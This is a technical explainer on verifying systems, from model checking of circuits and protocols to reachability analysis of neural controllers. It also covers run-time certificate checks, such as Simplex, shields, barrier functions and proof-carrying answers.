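Skipping different orders of the same actions is valid only if the actions do not affect each other and the specification does not depend on their order. It helps most with programs and protocols whose parts run at their own pace. Burch and colleagues note that it does not help with circuits in which every part updates at each clock tick, because there are no different orders to skip.

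### Unrolling the system for a SAT solver

*Bounded model checking* checks whether the system can violate the specification within K steps. It copies the system's variables for each moment and writes a logical formula that links each copy to the next. The formula is satisfiable exactly when such a violation exists, and a satisfying assignment describes the run that leads to it. A program called a SAT solver determines whether the formula is satisfiable. According to *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026), modern solvers routinely handle practical formulas with millions of variables.

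Whether this works depends on how solving time grows with K. In *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 766 hardware verification problems and unrolled each one to every depth from 1 to 100. Solving time grew linearly for 333 of them, polynomially but faster than linearly for 268, and exponentially for 148. They could not classify the other 17. They turned off some of the solver's usual optimisations, so the full solver might do better, and the results don't prove how solving time grows beyond depth 100.

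The easy problems differed from the hard ones in the size of the summaries that the solver could use at the boundary between one part of the formula and the next. In the crossing example, "if the signal is green, the gate is closed" may be the only fact about the past that the solver needs at a boundary. On the linear problems, the solver usually derived small summaries one after another. On the exponential ones, the summaries that Zhang and colleagues sampled grew exponentially. When they scrambled easy formulas, the summaries became larger and the solver slowed down. Several popular measures of a formula's structure did not distinguish the easy problems from the hard ones.

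If the solver finds no violation, it has proved safety only for the first K steps. The 40 switches, for example, would pass every check of up to a trillion steps.

### Building an invariant

One way to prove safety for any number of steps is to find an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that implies the specification. The crossing's specification is not an invariant by itself, because it allows a state in which a train is approaching, the gate is open and the signal is green. The crossing never reaches this state, but if it did, the next step could put the train on the road with the gate open. Adding the condition that the gate is closed whenever the signal is green gives an invariant.

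IC3, also called PDR, is an algorithm published by Aaron Bradley in 2011 that finds such conditions automatically. It maintains a series of sets F₀, F₁, F₂, …, where Fₖ contains every state the system can reach within k steps, and usually many others. As the pseudocode in *AutoPDR* (2026) shows, IC3 looks for a state in the latest set that is one step from a violation, then searches backwards from it. If the search reaches an initial state, the violation is real. Otherwise, IC3 drops as many details of the state as it can, then adds a condition that excludes every state matching the rest. In the example, the condition on the signal and the gate excludes a third of all combinations for that crossing, regardless of the states of the other 39 crossings. When two neighbouring sets become equal, that set is an invariant.

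IC3 works poorly when every invariant is complicated, and arithmetic is again a common cause. *SecIC3* (2026) reports attempts to prove that secret data cannot influence what an attacker observes. Within an hour, a leading IC3 tool proved this for only the first 62 clock cycles of a division circuit and the first 14 of a multiplication circuit. A version adapted to such security properties reached 103 and 15 cycles.

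### Leaving out details

Another approach is to verify a simplified system that can do everything the real one can, and possibly more. If the simplified system is safe, so is the real one. In *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, the model checker starts with a very simple version and adds detail only when it finds a counterexample that the real system can't produce.

To verify crossing 7, for example, the model checker may keep only that crossing's train and gate, and allow the signal to be red or green at any time. It then finds a violation in which a train gets a green signal while the gate is open. The real system cannot follow this run because its signal would still be red, so the model checker adds the signal's rules and tries again. This time it finds the 10 safe states and stops, without having examined the other 39 crossings.

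The method saves little if the specification depends on nearly every detail of the system. For example, whether an encryption circuit can output a particular number may depend on all its bits, and then the refinement continues until it has rebuilt the whole circuit.

### Checking each part under an assumption

Now suppose the 40 crossings lie on the same line, and a train that leaves one section enters the next. Each signal turns green only if the next section is also empty. This rules out some combinations of states, but about 5 × 10³⁵ remain.

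The crossings now depend on one another. Each controller assumes that its section is empty once a train has left. If a second train had followed the first onto the road, the gate could open while the second was still there. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* deals with this by checking the following claim for each section:

*If trains enter this section only when it is empty, then the gate is closed whenever a train is on the road, and trains enter the next section only when that one is empty.*

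The check involves the section's own 10 states and whether the next section is empty, so at most 20 states. The next section can become occupied only when this one sends it a train, and it may become empty again at any time. All 40 checks together cover at most 800 states, because the state counts are now added across sections instead of multiplied. If the depot sends trains into the first section only when it is empty, the first check shows that the second section's assumption holds, the second check does the same for the third section, and so on. Because the crossings are identical, a single check would cover a line of any length.

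Sometimes two parts each rely on the other's guarantee. We can then reason forward in time to show that neither can be the first to break its guarantee. This works for safety properties, but not for guarantees that something will eventually happen. For example, if two people each promise to go through a door once the other has gone, both can wait forever without breaking their promise.

The crossings are easy because one short assumption about a section's neighbour is enough to check that section. The components of the Turing machine also form a line, but a cell's next step may depend on the whole tape, so there may be no short assumption to use. Even when one exists, somebody has to find it. Jamieson Cobleigh, George Avrunin and Lori Clarke tested automatically generated assumptions in 2008, trying every way to divide each example system in two. They could verify larger systems this way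 than by checking the whole system at once, but only in a few cases, and the systems were only slightly larger.

### How large are the systems that tools can check?

The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty, so competitions mostly report how many problems each tool solves. The 2025 hardware competition started with 20,532 problems (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025, *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*). The organizers removed about a quarter that every tool could solve within ten seconds, and chose from the rest at random. Each tool had an hour per problem on a machine with 16 cores.

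rIC3 won on circuits described bit by bit, solving 274 of 330 problems. It proved 175 circuits safe and found violations in 99. Circuits with memory arrays were harder, and the best tool solved only 165 of 310. Of the 640 problems that described circuits using whole numbers instead of single bits, 171 were not solved by any tool.

In the track that rIC3 won, tools must provide a certificate for each circuit they report as safe. Biere, Froleyks and Preiner (2025), in a short paper also titled *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*, explain that the certificate is itself a circuit, which must simulate the original and come with an invariant. A separate program checks both conditions with SAT solvers. Solving all the bit-level problems took 900 hours of running time, and checking the answers took 33 hours on smaller machines. Of the 992 safety certificates, 9 failed the checks, as did 23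 of the 833 reported violations. When certificates became compulsory in 2024, rIC3 still outperformed the previous best tool, which did not produce certificates.

Certificates also make it safer to let AI modify a model checker. *IC3-Evolve* (2026) uses language models to rewrite the rules of thumb that guide an IC3 tool's search, and it screens the changes using proofs and counterexamples. A bad rule can then waste time, but it should not lead to a wrong answer.

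The Model Checking Contest uses Petri nets, which describe systems such as communication protocols and supply chains as tokens moving between places. *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,953 nets that the organisers generated from 147 models. The largest of the new nets has 130,004 places. If each place holds at most one token, such a net could have up to 2^130,004 states. With up to an hour and 16 gigabytes of memory, tools answered about 95 per cent of the questions about whether a net can reach a certain kind of state, but a much smaller share of the questions about figures such as the exact number of reachable states. A tool can often decide whether a system is safe without knowing all its states.

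### Adding probabilities

Real gates and sensors sometimes fail, so engineers may want to prove that the probability of an accident is low enough. *Probabilistic model checking* computes such probabilities exactly or to within a known error.

Suppose a controller tries to close a gate, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9. With probability 0.099, the attempt fails harmlessly and the controller tries again. With probability 0.001, the gate stays open but the sensor reports that it is closed. The probability p that this dangerous error eventually happens satisfies p = 0.001 + 0.099p, so p is about 0.0011. A larger system has one such equation for each state, and the equations depend on one another. If the system also contains choices without known probabilities, such as which route a dispatcher picks, the model checker has to find the worst case over all ways of making them. Linear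 programming can do this in time polynomial in the number of states.

When complexity is measured in terms of the size of the description, the problem remains in PSPACE if every choice is random. If some choices are random and others are not, it is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

Probabilities also weaken several of the remedies. An ordinary decision diagram has two possible results, since a state is either in the set or not. A diagram of probabilities needs a separate result for each value, and if a million states have a million different probabilities, it is no shorter than a list. Storing one 8-byte number for each of a billion states takes 8 gigabytes, and 10²⁰ states are infeasible without some regularity. A violation is also harder to describe, because it may take many runs, each very unlikely,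 to push the total probability above the limit.

Simulation avoids the state-space explosion because each run visits only the states along its path. But it takes about three billion runs without an accident to be 95 per cent confident that the accident rate is at most one in a billion runs.

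## What changes when the system is physical and has a neural controller?

The level crossing had only 18 combinations of states because the model left out the train's position and speed. These are real numbers, so a model that includes them has infinitely many states, and a model checker can't list them one by one. It has to work with regions of states instead, and it can usually describe those regions only approximately. If a neural network controls the system, the verifier has to approximate the network as well.

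### Continuous motion with switches

A *hybrid system* combines continuous change with discrete switches. Suppose a thermostat signals a heater to turn on when a room cools to 19 degrees and off when it warms to 21, and the heater takes up to six minutes to respond. The room warms by 2 to 3 degrees an hour while the heater is on, and cools by 1 to 2 degrees an hour while it is off. The state consists of the heater's mode, the temperature and the time since the last signal.

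This system is easy to verify by hand. Six more minutes of cooling can take the room from 19 degrees to 18.8 at the lowest, and six more minutes of warming can take it from 21 to 21.3 at the highest. A room that starts at 20 degrees therefore always stays between 18.8 and 21.3.

No algorithm can do the same for every hybrid system, but an algorithm can do it for systems whose only continuous quantities are clocks. *Timed automata* are finite systems with clocks that all run at the same speed. A step can reset a clock to zero, and a rule can compare a clock with a whole number, as in "the gate closes within 20 seconds of the train passing the sensor".

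*A theory of timed automata* (Alur and Dill, 1994) showed that the possible clock readings of a timed automaton fall into finitely many groups of equivalent readings. Two sets of readings are equivalent, meaning they allow the same future steps, if their whole-number parts agree, their fractional parts come in the same order, and the same clocks show exact whole numbers. For example, readings of 0.3 and 0.7 are equivalent to readings of 0.1 and 0.2, because the second clock will reach 1 first in both cases. Once a clock has passed the largest number in its rules, its exact reading no longer matters. Two clocks whose largest numbers are 2 and 1 have 28 groups of equivalent readings.

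The number of groups grows quickly. For ten clocks and rules with constants up to 10, Alur and Dill's upper bound is about 10²³ groups. But an algorithm can explore the groups while storing only a few at a time. The problem is PSPACE-complete, like reachability in a finite system described by a circuit or a program.

### Where verification becomes undecidable

In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (1998, first presented in 1995), Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues went beyond clocks by allowing variables whose rate of change lies within a fixed range, such as a water level that falls by 2 to 4 centimetres per second when a valve is open and rises by 1 to 3 when it is closed. Reachability remains in PSPACE if the system never compares variables that have different ranges of rates and always gives a variable a new value when its range changes.

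Most physical systems break the second condition. When the heater turns on, the room starts to warm from whatever temperature it had. Henzinger and colleagues proved that dropping either condition makes reachability undecidable. Adding a single stopwatch to a timed automaton is enough to make it undecidable. A stopwatch is a clock that can pause, such as one that records the heater's total running time.

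The proof uses the system to simulate a machine whose memory is two counters, each of which can hold an arbitrarily large whole number. Such a machine can compute anything a Turing machine can, so its halting problem is also undecidable. The simulation requires unlimited precision, as did the ReLU network's simulation of a Turing machine. The result still allows a particular thermostat to be verified, but it rules out a tool that settles every case. Practical tools therefore usually cover a limited period of time, and they are sound but incomplete.

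### Following a set of states through time

The most common method computes the reachable set step by step. It starts with a box that contains all allowed starting states and computes where the system can be after, say, a tenth of a second. The exact set is usually a curved shape too complicated to store, so the tool encloses it in a simpler shape and starts the next step from there. The tool also has to enlarge each set slightly to cover the moments between steps. If none of these enclosures touches an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the real system may never reach that state.

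The error accumulates because each step treats the extra states from the previous step as reachable. Suppose the states form a square that rotates by 45 degrees per step without changing size. The smallest upright box around the rotated square has sides √2 times as long. The next step rotates that box and encloses it in a larger one. After eight steps the square is back where it started, but the computed box has sides 16 times as long. Shorter steps increase the error, and the factor for a full turn approaches e^(2π), or about 535, as the steps shrink.

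Tools can avoid this error, known as the wrapping effect, by using shapes that rotate with the set. But more complicated shapes take longer to compute with, and nonlinear motion bends the set in ways the shapes cannot match exactly.

Switching also makes verification harder, because after a few hours the thermostat's heater may be on or off depending on the exact starting temperature, and the tool has to follow both possibilities. A building with 40 independent thermostats has 2⁴⁰ combinations of modes, so the state-space explosion occurs here too.

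### A billion dimensions

The error need not accumulate if the motion is linear and has no switches. The state at time t is then a fixed matrix times the starting state, so a tool can compute each set directly from the first. The tool can solve a linear program to check whether any allowed starting state leads to an unsafe state at that time.

Bak, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*, used this to analyse how heat flows through a block. They divided the block into 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 points, each with its own temperature, and computed the highest temperature its centre could reach in about 30 hours of computing time. Earlier methods for linear systems had handled a few thousand variables.

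For a system with even a million variables, the full matrix would fill 8 terabytes. Bak and colleagues avoided computing it because they needed only a small part of it. The only uncertainty was the starting temperature of one heated region, and the only output was the temperature at the centre. At any given time, the centre temperature is a fixed multiple of the starting temperature, so a single simulation covers every possible starting temperature. It also helped that each point exchanges heat only with its neighbours.

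They also verified a system made of 2,714,654 copies of a 28-variable helicopter model, 76 million variables in total. The helicopters do not affect one another, and the specification limits the average of one variable across all of them. Since they all have the same range of starting states, the worst average equals the worst value for a single helicopter, so analyzing one 28-variable model would have given the same answer.

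The results also guarantee less than a full proof would. Bak and colleagues checked safety only at separate moments, such as every tenth of a second for the helicopters, and used ordinary computer arithmetic with a small error tolerance. For nonlinear systems, they estimated that one leading kind of tool can handle up to around ten variables.

### Grids over the state space

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* finds the states from which at least one controller could keep the system safe, whereas the methods so far analyse a system whose controller is already fixed. For example, a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so at that speed it can avoid hitting an obstacle more than 25 metres away. This car has only two state variables, distance and speed, and a simple formula gives the boundary between safe and unsafe states. Most systems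 have no such formula, so engineers compute the boundary numerically on a grid.

For each state s, the method computes a value V(s), the smallest gap to the obstacle that will ever occur if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbances are as bad as possible. In discrete time, V satisfies

V(s) = min( gap(s), maxₐ min_w V(f(s, a, w)) )

where f(s, a, w) is the next state after action a and disturbance w. The computation starts with V(s) = gap(s) at every grid point and applies the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. The states with a positive value form the largest safe invariant set, meaning the largest set of safe states in which some available action can always keep the system. Since the next state usually falls between grid points, the method has to estimate its value from nearby points, and the result is approximate.

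A grid with 100 points per axis needs 10,000 points for two state variables and 10¹² for six, or 8 terabytes at 8 bytes per point. A robot arm with six joints has twelve state variables, a position and a speed for each joint, so its grid needs 10²⁴ points, or 8 trillion terabytes. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that the choice of action can add a second exponential factor, because a simple implementation tries every combination of control inputs at every point.

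Neural networks can learn an approximation of V without a grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, 2026) does this for test problems with up to 80 dimensions and uses the method to keep a small radio-controlled car from crashing. But a learned value can be wrong, and in high dimensions there is no exact value to compare it with. In tests on a quadrotor drone modelled with ten state variables, the method in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) had fewer collisions than its competitors, but it still had some from states near the edge of the region it classified as safe.

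### Putting a neural network in the loop

The simplest way to verify the closed loop of a neural controller and its environment is to compute bounds on the network's output, pass them to a tool that computes the system's motion, and repeat. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a 2026 survey, notes that early methods of this kind often had large errors.

For example, suppose the state x lies between −1 and 1, the network outputs u = −0.5x, and the next state is x + u. The real state halves at every step. But a tool that passes on only the bounds, −1 to 1 for x and −0.5 to 0.5 for u, computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for x + u, because the bounds don't show that u is negative whenever x is positive. After ten steps, the real state is within 0.001 of zero, but the computed range extends from about −58 to 58, so the tool cannot prove that the controller works well.

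In this example the bounds on the network were exact. With real networks, the bounds loosen as the set of states grows. If the weighted sum entering a ReLU neuron lies between 1 and 1.2, the neuron is always active and adds no error. If errors in the motion widen this range to between −0.2 and 1.2, the verifier can no longer determine whether the neuron is active, and the usual straight-line upper bound is too high by up to 0.17. This widens the range of possible actions and so enlarges the next set of states, which leaves more neurons undecided.

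One remedy is to track how the action depends on the state. If the tool records the action u as −0.5x instead of as a range, it computes the next state as 0.5x. Another is to split the starting set into smaller boxes and verify each separately, but halving the range of each of twelve variables gives 4,096 boxes.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a tool that treats the whole run as one large network in which copies of the controller alternate with approximations of the system's motion. A cruise controller with 100 neurons that acts 50 times becomes a network with 5,000 neurons, plus the parts that represent the car. CLIPPER then applies branch and bound, and can split on a neuron, the starting state or the state at any later step.

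They tested it on 12 problems from the main competition for such systems, converted to discrete time. CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications that hold, and it computed reachable sets for the four problems whose specifications fail. No tool settled the remaining two problems, a quadrotor and a spacecraft. The next best tool, CORA, handled eight of the 12. CORA was faster on the three problems that involve turning vehicles, probably because CLIPPER encloses each set in an upright box, which leads to the wrapping effect. Akinwande and colleagues still call scalability the central obstacle in this field.

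### The 2026 competition

The ARCH-COMP competition's 2026 results for neural controllers appeared in July. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, performed on 12 benchmarks. Each benchmark consists of a physical model, one or more trained controllers, a set of starting states and a specification. The table shows the best result any tool achieved.

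| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | proved |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advice given | 10 s | some cases proved, others refuted |
| Oscillating cart | 4 | 5 or 20 s | proved |
| Car steering to a target | 4 | 10 s | proved |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.4 or 1 s | one controller proved, one refuted |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 6 s | proved |
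| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | proved only for fewer starting states |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | not settled |
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | proved |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | proved |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | refuted |

The number of variables does not determine how hard a system is to verify. The airplane has twelve variables, but three tools showed within seven seconds that its controller is unsafe by following a single run. Proving the quadrotor safe required covering every starting state. CORA did this in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only when it cut the range of each uncertain starting value to a hundredth of its original width.

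The two problems that remain open have only four variables each. The controller for the pole acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds, and the error can grow with each action. CORA verified this benchmark after shrinking each starting range to 40 per cent of its width, which leaves about 2.6 per cent of the original set.

For the spacecraft, Sasaki and colleagues blame the specification, a nonlinear speed limit that falls as the craft approaches its target. The limit also leaves little room for error. The fastest starting speed is 0.396 metres per second, and the limit at the closest starting point is 0.403 metres per second, so an enclosure that overestimates the speed by 2 per cent fails. JuliaReach could prove the specification after halving the range of starting velocities.

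Training can make controllers, like image classifiers, much easier to verify. The obstacle benchmark has two controllers, one trained the ordinary way on single states and the other trained on sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

A proof also depends on details of the model that may look unimportant. Three tools proved the single pendulum safe when the controller updates its action every 0.05 seconds. Immrax, which treats the controller as reacting continuously, found a violation. The specification also fails in the discrete-time version that Akinwande and colleagues used.

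Little has changed since the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), which covered five tools and the same 12 benchmarks. Four tools returned, and they proved, refuted and failed to settle essentially the same cases as before. The main improvement was speed. For example, JuliaReach's time for one of the double pendulum's controllers fell from 40 minutes to 14.

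### From one aircraft to a fleet or a grid

These benchmarks are far smaller than a fleet of vehicles or a power grid. None has more than two vehicles, and in those with two, only one has a neural controller. The networks have at most about a thousand neurons and receive numbers such as distance and speed, not camera images. The longest run lasts 40 seconds. A hundred quadrotors would have 1,200 state variables, and even a simple model of a power grid has two for each generator, with nonlinear connections between them and switches that open and close lines.

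Systems of this size therefore have to be verified in parts, which works best when the parts do not interact. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) shows that the reachable set of each part can then be computed separately and the results combined without loss of accuracy. For example, if a drone moves independently in three directions, each with its own position, speed and control input, three grids of 10,000 points can replace one grid of 10¹².

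Vehicles that have to avoid one another affect each other's motion. A fleet of a hundred vehicles has 4,950 pairs, and proving each pair safe on its own does not guarantee that the whole fleet is safe, because a vehicle that swerves to avoid a second may hit a third.

When the parts do interact, engineers can use a version of assume-guarantee reasoning that control engineers call a *small-gain* argument. Suppose one can prove for each generator in a grid that its frequency never deviates from normal by more than 0.1 hertz plus 0.4 times the largest deviation among its neighbours. If D is the largest deviation anywhere in the grid, then D ≤ 0.1 + 0.4D, so D is at most about 0.17 hertz. This bound does not depend on the number of generators, and each proof involves only one generator and its connections.

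If the factor of 0.4 were 1 or more, the inequality would give no bound, even if the grid were stable. We therefore have to prove that each generator dampens disturbances from its neighbours. If a generator has a neural controller, proving this is itself a closed-loop verification problem, and the result has to hold for as long as the grid runs, not just for 40 seconds.

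## How does checking a certificate for each action work?

An action-level check covers only the action that a neural controller has just proposed, whereas a closed-loop proof has to cover every action the controller might choose in every state the system can reach. If the proposed action fails the check, a simple, verified fallback controller takes over. This can keep the system safe even though nobody has verified the neural controller.

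### Two questions

Let I be a safe invariant set, in which some available action can always keep the system. Verifying a policy π and checking a single action a then lead to different questions:

*For every state s in I and every disturbance w, is f(s, π(s), w) in I?*

*In this state s, for every disturbance w, is f(s, a, w) in I?*

The first question contains π, so a verifier has to work out how the network's weights turn every possible state into an action. In the second, s is a list of sensor readings and a might be a steering angle of 3 degrees. The network has already run once to produce a, and its weights no longer matter. The check is the same whether the 3 degrees came from 300 neurons, a trillion parameters or a human driver. Its cost depends on the world model f, the possible disturbances and the description of I. (If f is itself a large neural network, the second question can be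 hard too.)

Checking each action lets engineers prove that the policy, the checker and the fallback controller are safe together, whatever the policy is, but not that the policy is safe by itself. The proof requires the system to start in I, the checker to be sound, and the fallback controller to always have an action that keeps the system in I.

The system repeats the same loop in every control period:

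1. The policy proposes an action for the current state.
2. In some designs, the policy or a helper program attaches a certificate.
3. A small, trusted checker determines whether the action keeps the system in I.
4. If it does, the system carries out the action. If it doesn't, or if the checker runs out of time, the fallback controller acts instead.

The fallback controller usually has to do more than switch the system off. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that disabling the controller of a moving car would be unsafe.

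### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a car drives towards a stationary obstacle at v = 20 metres per second. It can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared and brake at B = 6, and its controller sets a new acceleration every T = 0.1 seconds. The car must never hit the obstacle.

The check has to ensure that the car can still stop after the action, not only that it will avoid a crash for the next 0.1 seconds. With a gap of 10 metres, the car would not crash in that time, because it travels only about 2 metres, but the gap would already be too short for it to stop.

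Braking from speed v takes v/B seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the stopping distance is v²/(2B), or 33.3 metres at 20 metres per second. The states in which the gap is at least the stopping distance form a safe invariant set. If the car accelerates at a for one period, it travels vT + ½aT² and reaches the speed v + aT. The action is therefore acceptable if

gap ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2B)

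For full acceleration, the right-hand side is 2.01 + 34.00, or about 36.0 metres. Holding the speed needs only 35.3 metres, and full braking needs 33.3. With a gap of 35.5 metres, the checker would let the car hold its speed but not accelerate at the full 2 m/s².

An action that passes leaves a gap at least as long as the new stopping distance, so the car can still brake at the next step. Braking also keeps the car in the safe set, because its stopping distance shrinks by the distance it covers. For example, in the first 0.1 seconds of braking from 20 metres per second, the car covers 1.97 metres and its stopping distance falls from 33.33 to 31.36 metres. So if the car starts in the safe set, it always has a safe action.

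The table shows what happens if the policy demands full acceleration at every step, starting 40 metres from the obstacle.

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Gap needed to accelerate (m) | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 20.0 | 40.00 | 36.01 | accelerate |
| 0.1 | 20.2 | 37.99 | 36.71 | accelerate |
| 0.2 | 20.4 | 35.96 | 37.41 | brake |
| 0.3 | 19.8 | 33.95 | 35.32 | brake |

If the car kept braking, it would stop 1.28 metres short of the obstacle. But the checker would accept acceleration again once the speed fell below about 9.5 metres per second, so the car would end up closer to the obstacle without hitting it.

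### Checks that need only the proposed action

In this example the policy supplies only an acceleration, and the checker checks it using a formula that engineers proved beforehand. The *Simplex architecture* works the same way. According to Crenshaw (2008), Lui Sha's 2001 paper on it describes a system that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. The system keeps the safety of the high-assurance controller while gaining the features of the high-performance one.

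Simplex designers work out which states are *recoverable*, meaning that the fallback controller can keep the system safe from there. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to derive a switching rule from this set. The designer shrinks the set by the most that the state can change in one period, and the fallback controller takes over when the system leaves the smaller set. For the car, the difference between the gap and the stopping distance can shrink by at most about 2.7 metres per period. The rule therefore requires a gap of about 36.0 metres at 20 metres per second, whatever the policy proposes. This rule is simpler than the exact check, but at a gap of 35.5 metres it would prevent the car from even holding its speed.

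The certificate in this design is the proof that the fallback controller can recover from every state in the set. At run time, the checker only has to test whether the current state is in the set. The fallback can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground and uses a preset roll-and-pull manoeuvre as its fallback.

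A *shield* does a similar job for systems with finitely many states. Suppose a neural network controls the signal at the level crossing described earlier, and proposes turning it green while a train is approaching and the gate is open. The resulting state meets the specification, but the next step may violate it. To build the shield, a program first removes all states that violate the specification. It then removes any state in which every available action might lead to a removed state, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The remaining states form the largest safe invariant set, and the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the system inside it. This set is the certificate, and it is often stored as a table of allowed actions. Looking up an action is fast, but computing the table can run into the state-space explosion.

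Switching abruptly from full acceleration to full braking would be unpleasant for passengers. A *control barrier function* allows gentler corrections. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside a safe invariant set and negative outside it. In one common version, each action must satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(current state)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so h can lose at most a share γ of its value per period. For the car, h can be the gap minus the stopping distance. With γ = 1, the condition is the same as the check above. With γ = 0.3, the condition takes effect earlier. At 20 metres per second and a gap of 40 metres, h is 6.67 and may fall by at most 2.0, which rules out acceleration but allows the car to hold its speed. After one period at that speed, the car has to brake gently, at about 1.8 metres per second squared. The checker usually replaces a rejected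 action with the closest acceptable one.

The certificate is the function h, together with a proof that every state in the set has an action that meets the condition. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that switching rules based on such functions predict only one control period ahead, so they take little computation to evaluate. But if h describes a set much smaller than necessary, the rule rejects many harmless actions.

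All these checks rely on the world model. If the road is icy and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 66.7 metres to stop, and the formula for dry roads no longer guarantees that it stops in time. ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer presented in 2014, addresses part of this problem. An engineer first proves that a model of the car is safe with any controller that accelerates only when the gap is large enough. ModelPlex then turns the model into conditions on sensor readings and control commands, with a proof that the conditions are correct. One condition checks the proposed action, much like the formula above. Another checks whether the car's actual motion fits the model. If the car brakes for 0.1 seconds and slows by 0.3 metres per second instead of 0.6, the second condition fails, which shows that the safety proof no longer applies. By then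 it may be too late to stop. The certificate is the original proof, which links the run-time conditions to the safety of the whole system.

### Certificates that the proposer supplies

For many systems, nobody has a formula or table for a useful safe invariant set. In that case, the proposer can send evidence along with the action. This helps when the evidence is hard to find but easy to check, as with the earlier list of 300 mutual friends.

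Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) developed this idea for software. Suppose a computer's owner receives a program from a stranger and wants to know that it will access only the memory it is allowed to use. The owner publishes a safety policy, the stranger attaches a proof that the program obeys it, and a simple validator on the owner's computer checks the proof. If someone tampers with the program or the proof, validation usually fails, and if it still succeeds, the altered program is also safe.

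The validator must also make sure that the proof is about the right program. It computes the logical formula that needs proving from the code it received, then checks that the proof establishes this formula. An action-level check needs the same precaution, because otherwise a policy could submit a valid proof about a different action or about the state the car was in a minute ago.

In proof-carrying code, the proof covers everything the program might do, so the computer checks it once and can then run the program many times without further checks. Producing such a proof for a large neural network would mean verifying the whole network.

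*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which the certificate is a plan instead of a formal proof. The design avoids verifying the fallback controller, which is hard to do for nonlinear systems. One unverified controller proposes an action, and another unverified controller extends it into a sequence of commands that should keep the system safe forever. For the car, the sequence might be to accelerate for 0.1 seconds, brake for 3.4 seconds and then stay still. For aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air, the plan can end with each one flying in a circle that doesn't cross the others.

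The checker simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the checker stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the checker can't finish in time, the system continues with the last plan that passed. Mehmood and colleagues prove that if the system starts with a safe plan, the stored plan is always safe from the current state, whatever the two controllers propose. They note that a checker could satisfy this theorem by rejecting every new plan, so they prove a second one. The first controller stays in control throughout if every proposed action leaves a way to stay safe, the second controller always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the checker accepts every safe plan.

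If there are disturbances, one simulation is not enough, and the checker has to compute a reachable set while the system runs. This is easier than the closed-loop problems in the previous section because the checker starts from the current state and already knows the commands, so it doesn't have to track how a neural network would respond to each disturbance.

### Proofs attached to a model's answers

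The same approach can work for AI systems that give answers or make decisions instead of steering vehicles. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to send a proof with each answer. Their example is finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 252 and 198, the model should answer 18 and add the numbers 4 and −5, because

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18

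The verifier checks this equation and that 18 divides both 252 and 198. Any number that divides both must also divide the left-hand side, which equals 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. This is only a demonstration, since a computer can easily find the greatest common divisor without help.

The verifier must be sound, which means that on any input, even a model with unlimited computing power has at most a small probability of making it accept a wrong answer. In this example that probability is zero. The model's ability to prove its answers is guaranteed only on average over typical inputs. The best model in the experiment gave the right answer 98.6 per cent of the time but proved it only 96 per cent of the time, so a user who insisted on proofs would have to reject some correct answers.

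Amit and colleagues also let the verifier send the model a series of queries, some of them chosen at random. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that such an exchange can establish any true claim in PSPACE, including claims that probably have no short written certificate, while the verifier needs only polynomial time. In principle, a verifier could use this method to confirm that a system with 10⁴⁰ states is safe, but the model might need an infeasible amount of computation to answer the queries.

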